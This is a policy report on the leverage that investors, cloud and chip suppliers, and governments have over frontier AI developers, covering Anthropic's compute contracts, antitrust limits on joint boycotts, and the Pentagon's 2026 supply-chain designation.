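The argument that investors could slow the AI race relies mainly on funds that own shares in companies across the economy. Suppose a fund holds $75 billion of a developer's shares and $3 trillion of other companies' shares. Cutting corners on safety would make the developer 10% more valuable, a gain of $7.5 billion for the fund. But if it also added one percentage point to the chance of an AI disaster that cut the value of the fund's other shares by 30%, the fund would expect to lose $9 billion on them. The fund might also own shares in rivals that lost customers to the careless developer. Such a fund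 should want every developer to be careful, which the developers struggle to agree on among themselves.

These funds have little voting power at Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic. They could jointly threaten not to buy new shares, but US states have already sued fund managers over joint climate commitments. Fund managers also compete for customers, who can compare last year's returns much more easily than they can judge a small reduction in the risk of disaster.

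The evidence that investors drive the race is more direct. Investors pressed for Altman's return to OpenAI, made the company's funding depend on its becoming more conventional, and bought Anthropic's shares at about 22 times its annual rate of revenue. That price only makes sense if revenue keeps growing very quickly. Employees own shares too, so a long delay for safety testing would cost many of them a lot of money.

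Still, investors may have less control over particular decisions than this suggests. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 forum post, argues that markets favour profit-seeking companies over many years, but that investors often fail to stop terrible decisions in the short term. It gives the example of FTX, whose investors lost their entire investment.

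Anthropic's founders don't have to obey shareholders, but according to Mowshowitz, they still told investors that their main business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that they would lose to rivals if they failed. So removing investors' votes doesn't remove the pressure to race. Investors probably speed up the race more by supplying money than by giving orders, since it would be much slower if developers had to buy their chips with revenue.

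Investors who wanted to slow developers down would have to insist on the same safety condition before the next big sale of shares. Anthropic may not need another such sale soon, because it already had plenty of cash before it raised another $118 billion in November.

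## In-house chips, owned data centres and alternative capital

Developers can weaken a third party's leverage by spreading their purchases over several suppliers or by taking over a stage of supply themselves (vertical integration). The biggest developers are doing both, but they're growing so fast that some still buy more from outsiders each year.

### Whose chips, data centres and money

| Developer | Chips | Data centres | Money |
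|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Its own TPUs, plus Nvidia's | Mostly its own, plus capacity rented from SpaceX | Its profits, plus $41 billion from selling shares and notes in the third quarter of 2026 |
| **Meta** | Mostly Nvidia's, plus AMD's and its own | Its own and rented ones | Advertising, plus debt |
| **SpaceX (xAI)** | Nvidia's | Its own | $85.7 billion from its June 2026 share offering, plus rent from Anthropic and Google |
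| **OpenAI** | Mostly Nvidia's, with its own on the way | Microsoft's, Oracle's and others' | $122 billion raised in March 2026, mostly from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| **Anthropic** | Google's, Amazon's, Nvidia's and AMD's | Google's, Amazon's, Microsoft's, SpaceX's and others' | $132 billion on hand in September 2026, plus $118 billion from selling shares in November |
| **DeepSeek (China)** | Nvidia's and Huawei's | At least partly its own | Originally High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund |

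Google comes closest to independence, but its operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover what it is building. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Google's parent company spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, or 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (a kind of bond).

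Meta also pays for most of its construction with advertising revenue. But in October 2025, funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm, took an 80% stake in a $27 billion venture to build Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. The figure for SpaceX's share offering comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

OpenAI gets much of its money from its suppliers. Amazon put $50 billion into its March funding round, and Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each, according to inter.capital, an investment website. About half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

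### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its public offering. Its computing commitments are much larger. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in the October prospectus, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion from the November 10 version.

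Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the first 12 months, so Anthropic's September cash would cover the first year nearly twice over. With November's share sales, it has about $250 billion, or 28% of the total. But Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year. Its cash can't cover these bills, but it can pay them if its revenue keeps growing from the third quarter's annualised $68 billion.

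Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, describe the main cloud agreements:

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Ends | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| **Amazon** | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
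| **Microsoft** | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for any capacity it fails to deliver |
| **SpaceX** | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

None of the four makes up more than 14% of Anthropic's total commitments. That total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion Anthropic expects to pay for more of Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

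### Four suppliers, alone and together

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year using computing power that it buys in equal parts from four suppliers. If one supplier leaves, the other three have enough spare chips to replace 60% of what it supplied, so the developer loses $4 billion a year. If all four leave, nobody can replace them and it loses the whole $40 billion. A joint threat by all four suppliers is therefore ten times as large as a threat by one.

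If a safety condition costs $500 million, a supplier acting alone must have at least a 12.5% chance of catching and cutting off a careless developer to make compliance worthwhile for the developer. If all four suppliers act together, a 1.25% chance is enough. Adding a fifth supplier would weaken each one's threat, but it wouldn't protect the developer from a joint cut-off or from action by TSMC, which makes chips for all of them.

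Spreading purchases across suppliers also protects a developer less when chips are scarce. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic has "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion". A contract for a data centre provides no computing power until the building has permits and electricity. Anthropic also relied heavily on SpaceX in the third quarter, so losing SpaceX would have hurt it badly.

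### Long contracts tie the supplier's hands

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and the suppliers have promised to deliver that capacity. If Amazon decided in 2028 to withhold chips until Anthropic passed a safety audit that the contract didn't mention, Amazon would probably be in breach. If it still refused to deliver, Anthropic could end the agreement, and Amazon would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion.

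A supplier has the most leverage to demand a safety condition before it signs a contract. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have already signed contracts with no publicly known safety conditions. They will probably get more chances, because a customer growing this fast keeps needing more compute. Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March 2026 and were still amending it in October. They could have added an audit clause at signing or in any of the amendments.

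SpaceX kept the freedom to end its deal with Anthropic, so it has more leverage over Anthropic than a supplier of the same size with a ten-year contract. Developers that want protection from unpredictable suppliers will pay for long contracts, which also protect them from suppliers with good reasons to cut them off.

### Custom chips still need a foundry

Google has used its TPU chips in its own data centres since 2015, and Amazon has a similar chip called Trainium. These chips make Google and Amazon less dependent on Nvidia. Anthropic benefits less from them, because it is replacing Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, with two suppliers that have their own AI models. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to inter.capital.

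OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026, having designed it with Broadcom, a US chip company. OpenAI reports that getting from design to production took nine months and that OpenAI's own models helped. If AI keeps making chip design faster, Nvidia could lose its hold on developers sooner than you would expect from its sales. But OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference (running finished models), so it will still need other chips for training.

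*OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (TechNews, 2026) reports that TSMC makes Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference chip. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September. Samsung has its own foundries, so OpenAI would depend a little less on TSMC if Samsung made some of OpenAI's chips. Building its own foundry would cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars and take years.

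Custom chips have made Broadcom more important, because it helps design Google's TPUs and OpenAI's chip. Forlini lists it as Anthropic's largest infrastructure partner in 2026, with up to $42 billion in potential financing. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that company's debt, which totals about $35 billion. Broadcom could lose a lot of money if an accident ruined Anthropic, so it has a good reason to ask for a safety audit before guaranteeing more debt.

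Anthropic is also setting up data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini explains that partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic will still be a tenant, but fewer of its landlords will be competitors.

### Sovereign wealth funds as replacement investors

Investors are easier to replace than chip suppliers because their money is interchangeable. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, are probably the largest alternative source of capital. Anthropic named GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, among the leaders of a funding round. According to inter.capital, GIC and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, took part in Anthropic's May 2026 round, which raised $65 billion.

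Sovereign funds hold more than $13 trillion, so 0.5% of their assets would have paid for that entire round. If American pension funds insisted on a safety condition and a developer refused, a few sovereign funds could supply the money instead.

These funds might want something in return. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, Amodei defended seeking investment from Gulf states but acknowledged that the prospect of more money later could give them some soft power over Anthropic. A government could use that influence to ask for safety tests, but it might care more about getting a data centre built at home.

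### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek

US export rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, so Chinese developers have had to look for substitutes. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Switching to Huawei's chips is harder for training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on them and had gone back to Nvidia's.

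Huawei's chip supply is also small. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

A safety condition that Amazon or Nvidia imposed wouldn't apply to a developer using Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia. American developers could fairly complain that the condition slowed only them, though a rival with so little computing power would struggle to take advantage.

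When the government used chips as a chokepoint through the export rules, it gave China a strong reason to build its own chips. If Nvidia cut off American developers over safety, those developers would presumably put more money into custom chips too. A supplier may therefore lose leverage if it uses it often.

### Suppliers that own rivals or shares in their customers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all supply Anthropic while developing competing models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete. SpaceX told its investors in May that it had enough computing power for both its models and its customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. But Musk later said that SpaceX might need the chips back.

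Like Nvidia, Amazon owns shares in developers it supplies, which makes cutting them off costly. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values Amazon's holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion. If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose about $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments. But a precaution that made Anthropic's ruin one percentage point less likely would be worth about $2.4 billion to Amazon, nearly five times the $500 million that a safety condition cost in the earlier examples. Amazon therefore has good reason to press Anthropic to be careful, but very little reason to cut it off if it refuses.

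Google both owns shares in Anthropic and competes with it. Suppose cutting off Anthropic would reduce Anthropic's value by $50 billion and increase the value of Google's own AI business by $10 billion. If Google owned 14% of Anthropic, it would lose $7 billion on its shares but gain $3 billion overall, even if Anthropic had done nothing wrong. If it owned 25%, it would lose $2.5 billion overall. A shareholding restrains a rival only if it's large enough, and Anthropic's agreements limit Google to 14.99% unless Google waives the cap.

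The suppliers' financing terms reward growth. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets, and that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic has usually beaten its revenue targets. But if it delayed a big release for safety tests and missed a target, Google could defer some of the money. Google and Amazon already attach detailed conditions to their financing, so they could add one about safety.

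### Which links are tightening

A developer can produce a larger share of its own computing power and still buy more from others. Suppose it needs 100 units and produces 10. Two years later it needs 400 and produces 120. Its own share has risen from 10% to 30%, but it now buys 280 units instead of 90. If the cost of meeting a supplier's safety condition has grown more slowly than these purchases, the threat of losing that supply is a stronger reason to comply than before.

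Anthropic's dependence on short-term computing has grown. Its computing and infrastructure bill rose 77% between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose 47%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that short-term capacity turned a $974 million operating profit into a loss.

Caution may have contributed to this. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it can still pay its suppliers if demand disappoints. If those forecasts are right, demand will exceed the plan about nine times out of ten, and Anthropic must then turn customers away or buy computing power at short notice from whoever has spare capacity.

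Google is becoming more dependent on investors. It needed another $63 billion to $73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the parent company's commitments at $1.08 trillion. In June, Axios reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that borrowing has become more expensive for the industry and that several technology companies have dropped plans to go public. If money stays hard to raise, investors will be better able to set conditions.

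Nvidia's hold is probably weakening where custom chips work well, though the chip shortage hides this for now. AI developers still depend on foundries almost as much as before, because the new chips compete for capacity in the same few factories.

Some suppliers have also come to depend on the developers. Cape Fear Advisors compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's total revenue:

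| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| **Nscale** | About 2,300% |
| **SpaceX** | 63% |
| **Broadcom** | 39% |
| **Akamai** | 39% |
| **Alphabet** | 4.1% |
| **Microsoft** | 2.1% |
| **Amazon** | 1.5% |

Nscale, a British company that builds AI data centres, and Akamai, an American cloud company, have no frontier model of their own to favour, but losing Anthropic as a customer would do them serious financial harm. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon could easily do without Anthropic's payments, but all three own shares in the company and compete with it.

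## Antitrust law and government pressure

In the earlier example, four suppliers acting together could threaten a developer with ten times the loss that one could. But US antitrust law is much harsher on competitors that agree to refuse a customer than on a company that refuses alone. Government backing can solve this problem, though in 2026 the US government acted against a developer partly because of limits the developer had placed on its own model.

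### One refusal and a joint refusal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't cover a company acting alone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that a business may generally choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse them. If Amazon announced that it would sign new contracts only with audited developers, it would normally be within its rights.

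The main exception is for monopolists, which can break the law by refusing to deal in order to shut out a rival. A supplier with its own AI lab would therefore be wise to hold that lab to the same condition.

An agreement among competing suppliers to refuse a customer is a group boycott under antitrust law. The danger is that the customer has no other supplier. A joint safety condition would depend on that same lack of alternatives, so the conditions that developers would find hardest to avoid carry the greatest antitrust risk.

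### The gas burner without a seal of approval

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas suppliers and makers of rival burners, tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but never got the seal. It claimed that the burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that its competitors influenced them. It also alleged that the gas suppliers refused to supply gas to anyone who used an unapproved burner, which made the burner nearly impossible to sell.

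Radiant sued the association and ten of its members for three times its losses. The lower courts dismissed the case before trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co* (1961), ruling that Radiant's complaint described a violation of the Sherman Act. At that stage judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the Court didn't decide whether the burner was safe or whether the companies had conspired.

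The Court also didn't forbid industries from testing products and awarding seals. It objected to the alleged agreement to withhold gas from burners that lacked a seal.

### When courts look at the effects

Courts condemn some agreements without considering their benefits and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Since the 1980s the Supreme Court has moved many refusals to deal under the rule of reason.

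In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled a member without a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges should look at the effects of such an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't determine whether the expulsion was legal.

Courts treat agreements between a supplier and its customer more leniently than agreements between competitors. In *Business Electronics v. Sharp* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that supplier-customer agreements are automatically illegal only if they set resale prices, and in 2007 it dropped that exception. If Nvidia required a cloud company to serve only audited developers, a court would therefore normally judge the requirement by its effects on competition.

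Nvidia would have to be careful about how it obtained those promises, though. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers to sell less to discount warehouse clubs, each on the understanding that the others would do the same. An appeals court upheld a finding that this was a boycott among the toy makers. Nvidia could create the same problem by assuring each cloud company that its competitors had signed up.

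Good intentions offer little protection from antitrust liability. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe. *A Market Power Test for Noncommercial Boycotts*, a law review note, discusses a more lenient approach to boycotts with social or political aims, including an appeals court's decision to exempt a boycott by the National Organization for Women. Cloud companies that sell competing AI models would find it hard to argue that their boycott was non-commercial.

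### Cloud providers that serve only certified developers

Suppose Amazon, Google and Microsoft agree to rent large numbers of chips only to developers with a certificate from a testing body that they fund. A start-up fails the test, can't find enough chips elsewhere, and sues.

This looks uncomfortably like *Radiant Burners*, with computing power in place of gas, and the companies behind the test sell products that compete with the start-up's. The three could reply that the test protects the public and that the start-up could have rented from SpaceX or Oracle. A court might then weigh the effects, but the second argument becomes weaker as chips become scarcer.

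The possible damages are large enough to discourage the three companies from trying. If the start-up proved that it had lost $2 billion in profits, the court would triple that to $6 billion and could make any one of the companies pay all of it. A 5% chance of paying that much is an expected cost of $300 million. The cloud company in this report's earlier example avoided only $200 million of expected harm by enforcing, so the legal risk alone would deter it.

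Several things would lower the risk:

- **An open standard.** An independent body publishes the test and lets any developer take it. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld damages against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Cloud companies with their own models shouldn't control the vote on an AI standard.
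- **Independent decisions.** Each provider makes up its own mind about whether to require the certificate, as browser makers do when they remove a certificate authority. Similar behaviour doesn't prove an agreement by itself, but private assurances between competitors might.
- **An appeal.** A developer that fails can see the reasons and ask a different laboratory to repeat the test. This wouldn't make an illegal boycott legal, but it would make it harder to argue that the test was only an excuse to exclude a competitor.
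- **A statute.** Congress can require the certificate or exempt the agreement from antitrust law. A state can also shield a scheme if it clearly intends to limit competition and actively supervises the companies involved.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that the government had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise prices. Investors, insurers and compute providers could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would sue them for enforcing a common AI safety standard, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop a start-up harmed by the standard from suing.

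The Defense Production Act already offers a narrower legal route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. It is less clear whether they could extend it to AI safety tests, so a new statute would be safer.

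### What legal threats did to climate alliances

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, which eight large insurers founded in 2021 with UN support, committed its members to cutting the emissions linked to the businesses they insured. It didn't give them a list of clients to refuse, but Munich Re still left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk, and Zurich followed within days. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re were among those that left by the end of the month.

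The alliance dropped its requirement for members to set targets that July, but it still closed in 2024, having lost more than half of its roughly 30 members. No court had ruled that it was illegal. The large US banks also left the Equator Principles while the industry's joint climate commitments faced legal threats.

In November 2024, Texas and other Republican-led states sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the firms had used their shares in competing coal producers to reduce output. The states cited the firms' membership of climate alliances as evidence of a "syndicate", according to Claims Journal (2025). The firms had since pulled back from the alliances, but the states argued that leaving didn't undo the harm, because the firms still held the shares.

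In August 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports. This was a ruling on the complaint, like the one in *Radiant Burners*, not a finding that the firms had colluded.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. According to ESG Dive, its US businesses must also stay out of groups with climate-focused aims for investing or dealing with companies. BlackRock and State Street filed their defences on March 6, the Climate Litigation Database shows. Later that month, they asked the judge to narrow the case, and the states opposed the request in April, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

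The promises in the settlement matter more than the money, which is trivial for a firm that manages trillions of dollars. NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) describes "Passivity Commitments", under which Vanguard won't use divestment, or the threat of it, to encourage better corporate behaviour. If that applies to AI companies too, one of the world's largest shareholders has given up a way of pressing them to be careful.

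The threats have also had political effects. Texas blacklisted BlackRock, which it accused of boycotting fossil fuels, but later removed it from the list. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) describes the firm's return to favour as it invests in data centres and the gas plants that power them. An investment firm in BlackRock's position has good reason not to join a new campaign to slow those data centres' biggest customers.

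AI safety might attract less hostility than climate policy, because several AI companies' leaders have asked for common rules. But a developer denied investment, insurance or compute would have a stronger incentive to sue than most coal customers did, and would need only one sympathetic attorney general to have a state on its side.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits

Anthropic let the US military use Claude but banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the terms by February 27, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on February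 26.

Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes the designation as the first for an American company.

Taken literally, this would have been a far stronger threat than anything Musk posted about the SpaceX lease. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the US military, so they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a customer that has since committed at least $276 billion to them. If the three had agreed among themselves to drop Anthropic, Anthropic could have sued them for a boycott. But antitrust law doesn't bind the federal government, so Anthropic had to rely on the Constitution and procurement law.

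The formal orders were narrower. On March 6 the department told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Government lawyers later made several concessions about what contractors had to do, which the law firm Wiley lists in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*:

- They could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other government agencies.
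- The designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular military project.
- They could even use Claude as a general tool for writing national security software, unless the department separately told them not to.

These concessions concerned one of the two laws the department had used. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explains that Hegseth's wider ban has no legal effect, but that the designation under the other law still limited work on covered military systems.

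Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Law at issue** | A military procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Early order** | Blocked the designation from April 2 | Declined on April 8 to suspend it |
| **Main ruling** | For Anthropic, in August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, on September 25 |

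In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. At an earlier hearing covered by Lawfare, she called Hegseth's original ban a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on outsiders to stop dealing with the target. She accepted that his department could choose its own AI supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic so broadly.

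The appeals court in Washington emphasised control of the model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This reasoning is awkward for AI safety because a developer that keeps the ability to block dangerous uses can look like an unreliable supplier.

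On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

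The dispute reversed the usual calculation, because Anthropic risked losing business by keeping its limits. A 5% chance of losing $40 billion, for example, would have made the expected cost of keeping them $2 billion. Anthropic still kept them, but a developer less attached to its limits might have dropped them as soon as Hegseth set the deadline.

### Model licensing without a licensing law

The government also acquired a say over which models developers could release. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking for a "voluntary framework". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes how it would work:

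1. The National Security Agency assesses a model's hacking abilities through a classified process and decides whether the framework covers it.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model before other customers.

The order says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models, and they didn't return until July 1.

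War on the Rocks reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary. The warning apparently helped get a competitor's best products withdrawn from the market without Amazon withholding any chips. Jassy may have been sincerely worried, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a reason not to damage the company.

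Other developers responded by complying with government requests. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because developers now know what might happen to them if they decline a "voluntary" request.

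The legal basis looks weak. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export rules "a strained fit" for this purpose, partly because they don't treat access to text a model hasn't yet written as an export. But Anthropic complied without waiting for a court ruling, and waiting is hard for a company that is losing sales every day. Vanguard also gave in before anyone had proved the case against it.

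*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, 2026) notes that the government still hadn't published the finished framework in October. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who say that it excludes open models, which anyone can download, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Suppliers could hardly base a fair safety condition on the framework without being able to read it.

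### Whether to put the state behind private enforcement

A statute would solve the two biggest problems with a joint safety condition. If Congress required cloud companies to check for an audit certificate, a developer refused for lacking one couldn't call the refusal an illegal boycott or find a more lenient American provider. November's rule on remote access to chips already works this way for overseas data centres, although its purpose isn't AI safety.

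Some developers want the state involved. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico that no single lab should decide on its own, and that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations. The article's own, more cynical view is that big developers gain legitimacy from working with the government and can then help set rules that keep smaller rivals out.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power. The Anthropic cases strongly support this objection. An official who can tell cloud companies to drop a developer for skipping a safety test might also threaten to use that power because the developer's model refuses military work or its chief executive criticises the president.

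The Constitution gives developers some protection from government pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. Officials can't avoid free speech limits by pressuring a third party to act for them. But a developer would have to show that the government was punishing speech, which is difficult when officials can point to a plausible security risk.

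Refusing to pass a safety law wouldn't stop politicians from using the chokepoint, though. Hegseth and the Commerce Department relied on existing procurement and export laws. The objection is stronger against new powers, such as a government key that could switch off every chip in a data centre.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require public disclosure and court review. This would be a clear improvement, though the September ruling suggests that judges may still defer to the government on national security.

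Congress could limit officials' discretion with a law that names the tests, has independent auditors report whether a developer passed, and requires suppliers to act only on that result. Officials could still pressure the auditors, but they would have a harder time presenting a dispute about military contracts as a failed safety test.

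## When private enforcement works: the cases compared

Private enforcement has worked best for browser makers and nuclear insurers. Banks, cyber insurers and the companies that supply AI developers have achieved much less, each for different reasons.

| Enforcer | Does the target depend on it? | Can it see violations? | Does it gain by enforcing? | Do its competitors hold the same line? | Is there a clear standard? |
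|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Browser makers** | Yes: losing one big browser can ruin an authority | Mostly: public logs and reports, with some long delays | Yes: safer users and no lost revenue | Yes: they usually follow one another | Yes: the Baseline Requirements |
| **Equator banks** | Rarely: other banks will lend | Partly: consultants visit big projects | A little: failed projects don't repay loans | No: many lenders never joined | Mostly: the IFC standards, with exemptions in rich countries |
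| **Nuclear insurers** | Yes: the law requires cover | Yes: engineers inspect plants | Yes: they pay for accidents | Yes: they have no real competitors | Yes: detailed inspection grades |
| **Cyber insurers** | Seldom: clients can switch or go without | Poorly at first, better now | Partly: they can raise prices instead | Not at first, more since the ransomware losses | Only recently |
| **Insurers of AI developers** | No: the cover is small | Barely: developers needn't let them in | Only up to the policy limit | No: some cover AI and others exclude it | For AI agents, not frontier training |
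| **Cloud providers** | Yes, while chips are scarce | They see chips and hours, not safety tests | Seldom: they lose rent | No: a developer can move | No: their terms mostly cover misuse |
| **SpaceX, as Anthropic's landlord** | Yes: about half of Anthropic's recent computing bill | No: it has announced no audits | Mixed: it loses rent but slows a rival | No | No: only "harm humanity" |
| **Chipmakers and foundries** | Yes, but a cut-off works slowly | They see some chip locations, not safety tests | In theory | On China, by law; not on safety | On China, not on safety |
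| **Investors** | Only when money is short | Little beyond what the company tells them | Mixed: many profit from speed | No: others will buy the shares | No |

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic badly but has published no definition of harm. The Equator banks have a detailed standard, but their borrowers can find other lenders. Nine cases can't prove much, especially because they overlap and only two are clear successes. Comparing similar cases that ended differently gives a better idea of what matters.

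### Browsers and banks

Browser makers and the banks that signed the Equator Principles are competitors that adopted published rules without a government order. But a certificate authority needs every big browser to trust its certificates, while a mining company only needs enough banks to fund one loan.

Whether a company needs every enforcer or only one of them matters more than how strict each enforcer is. Suppose each of four enforcers independently has a 50% chance of refusing a company that breaks the rules. If the company needs all four, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If it needs only one, it suffers only when all four refuse, which has a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

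AI developers resemble the mining company when cloud providers have spare chips, and the certificate authority when chips are scarce.

### Nuclear and cyber insurance

Nuclear and cyber insurers both save money when their clients have fewer accidents, but only cyber clients could avoid an inspection by changing insurer. This became harder after the ransomware losses, because other insurers would probably have demanded similar security improvements.

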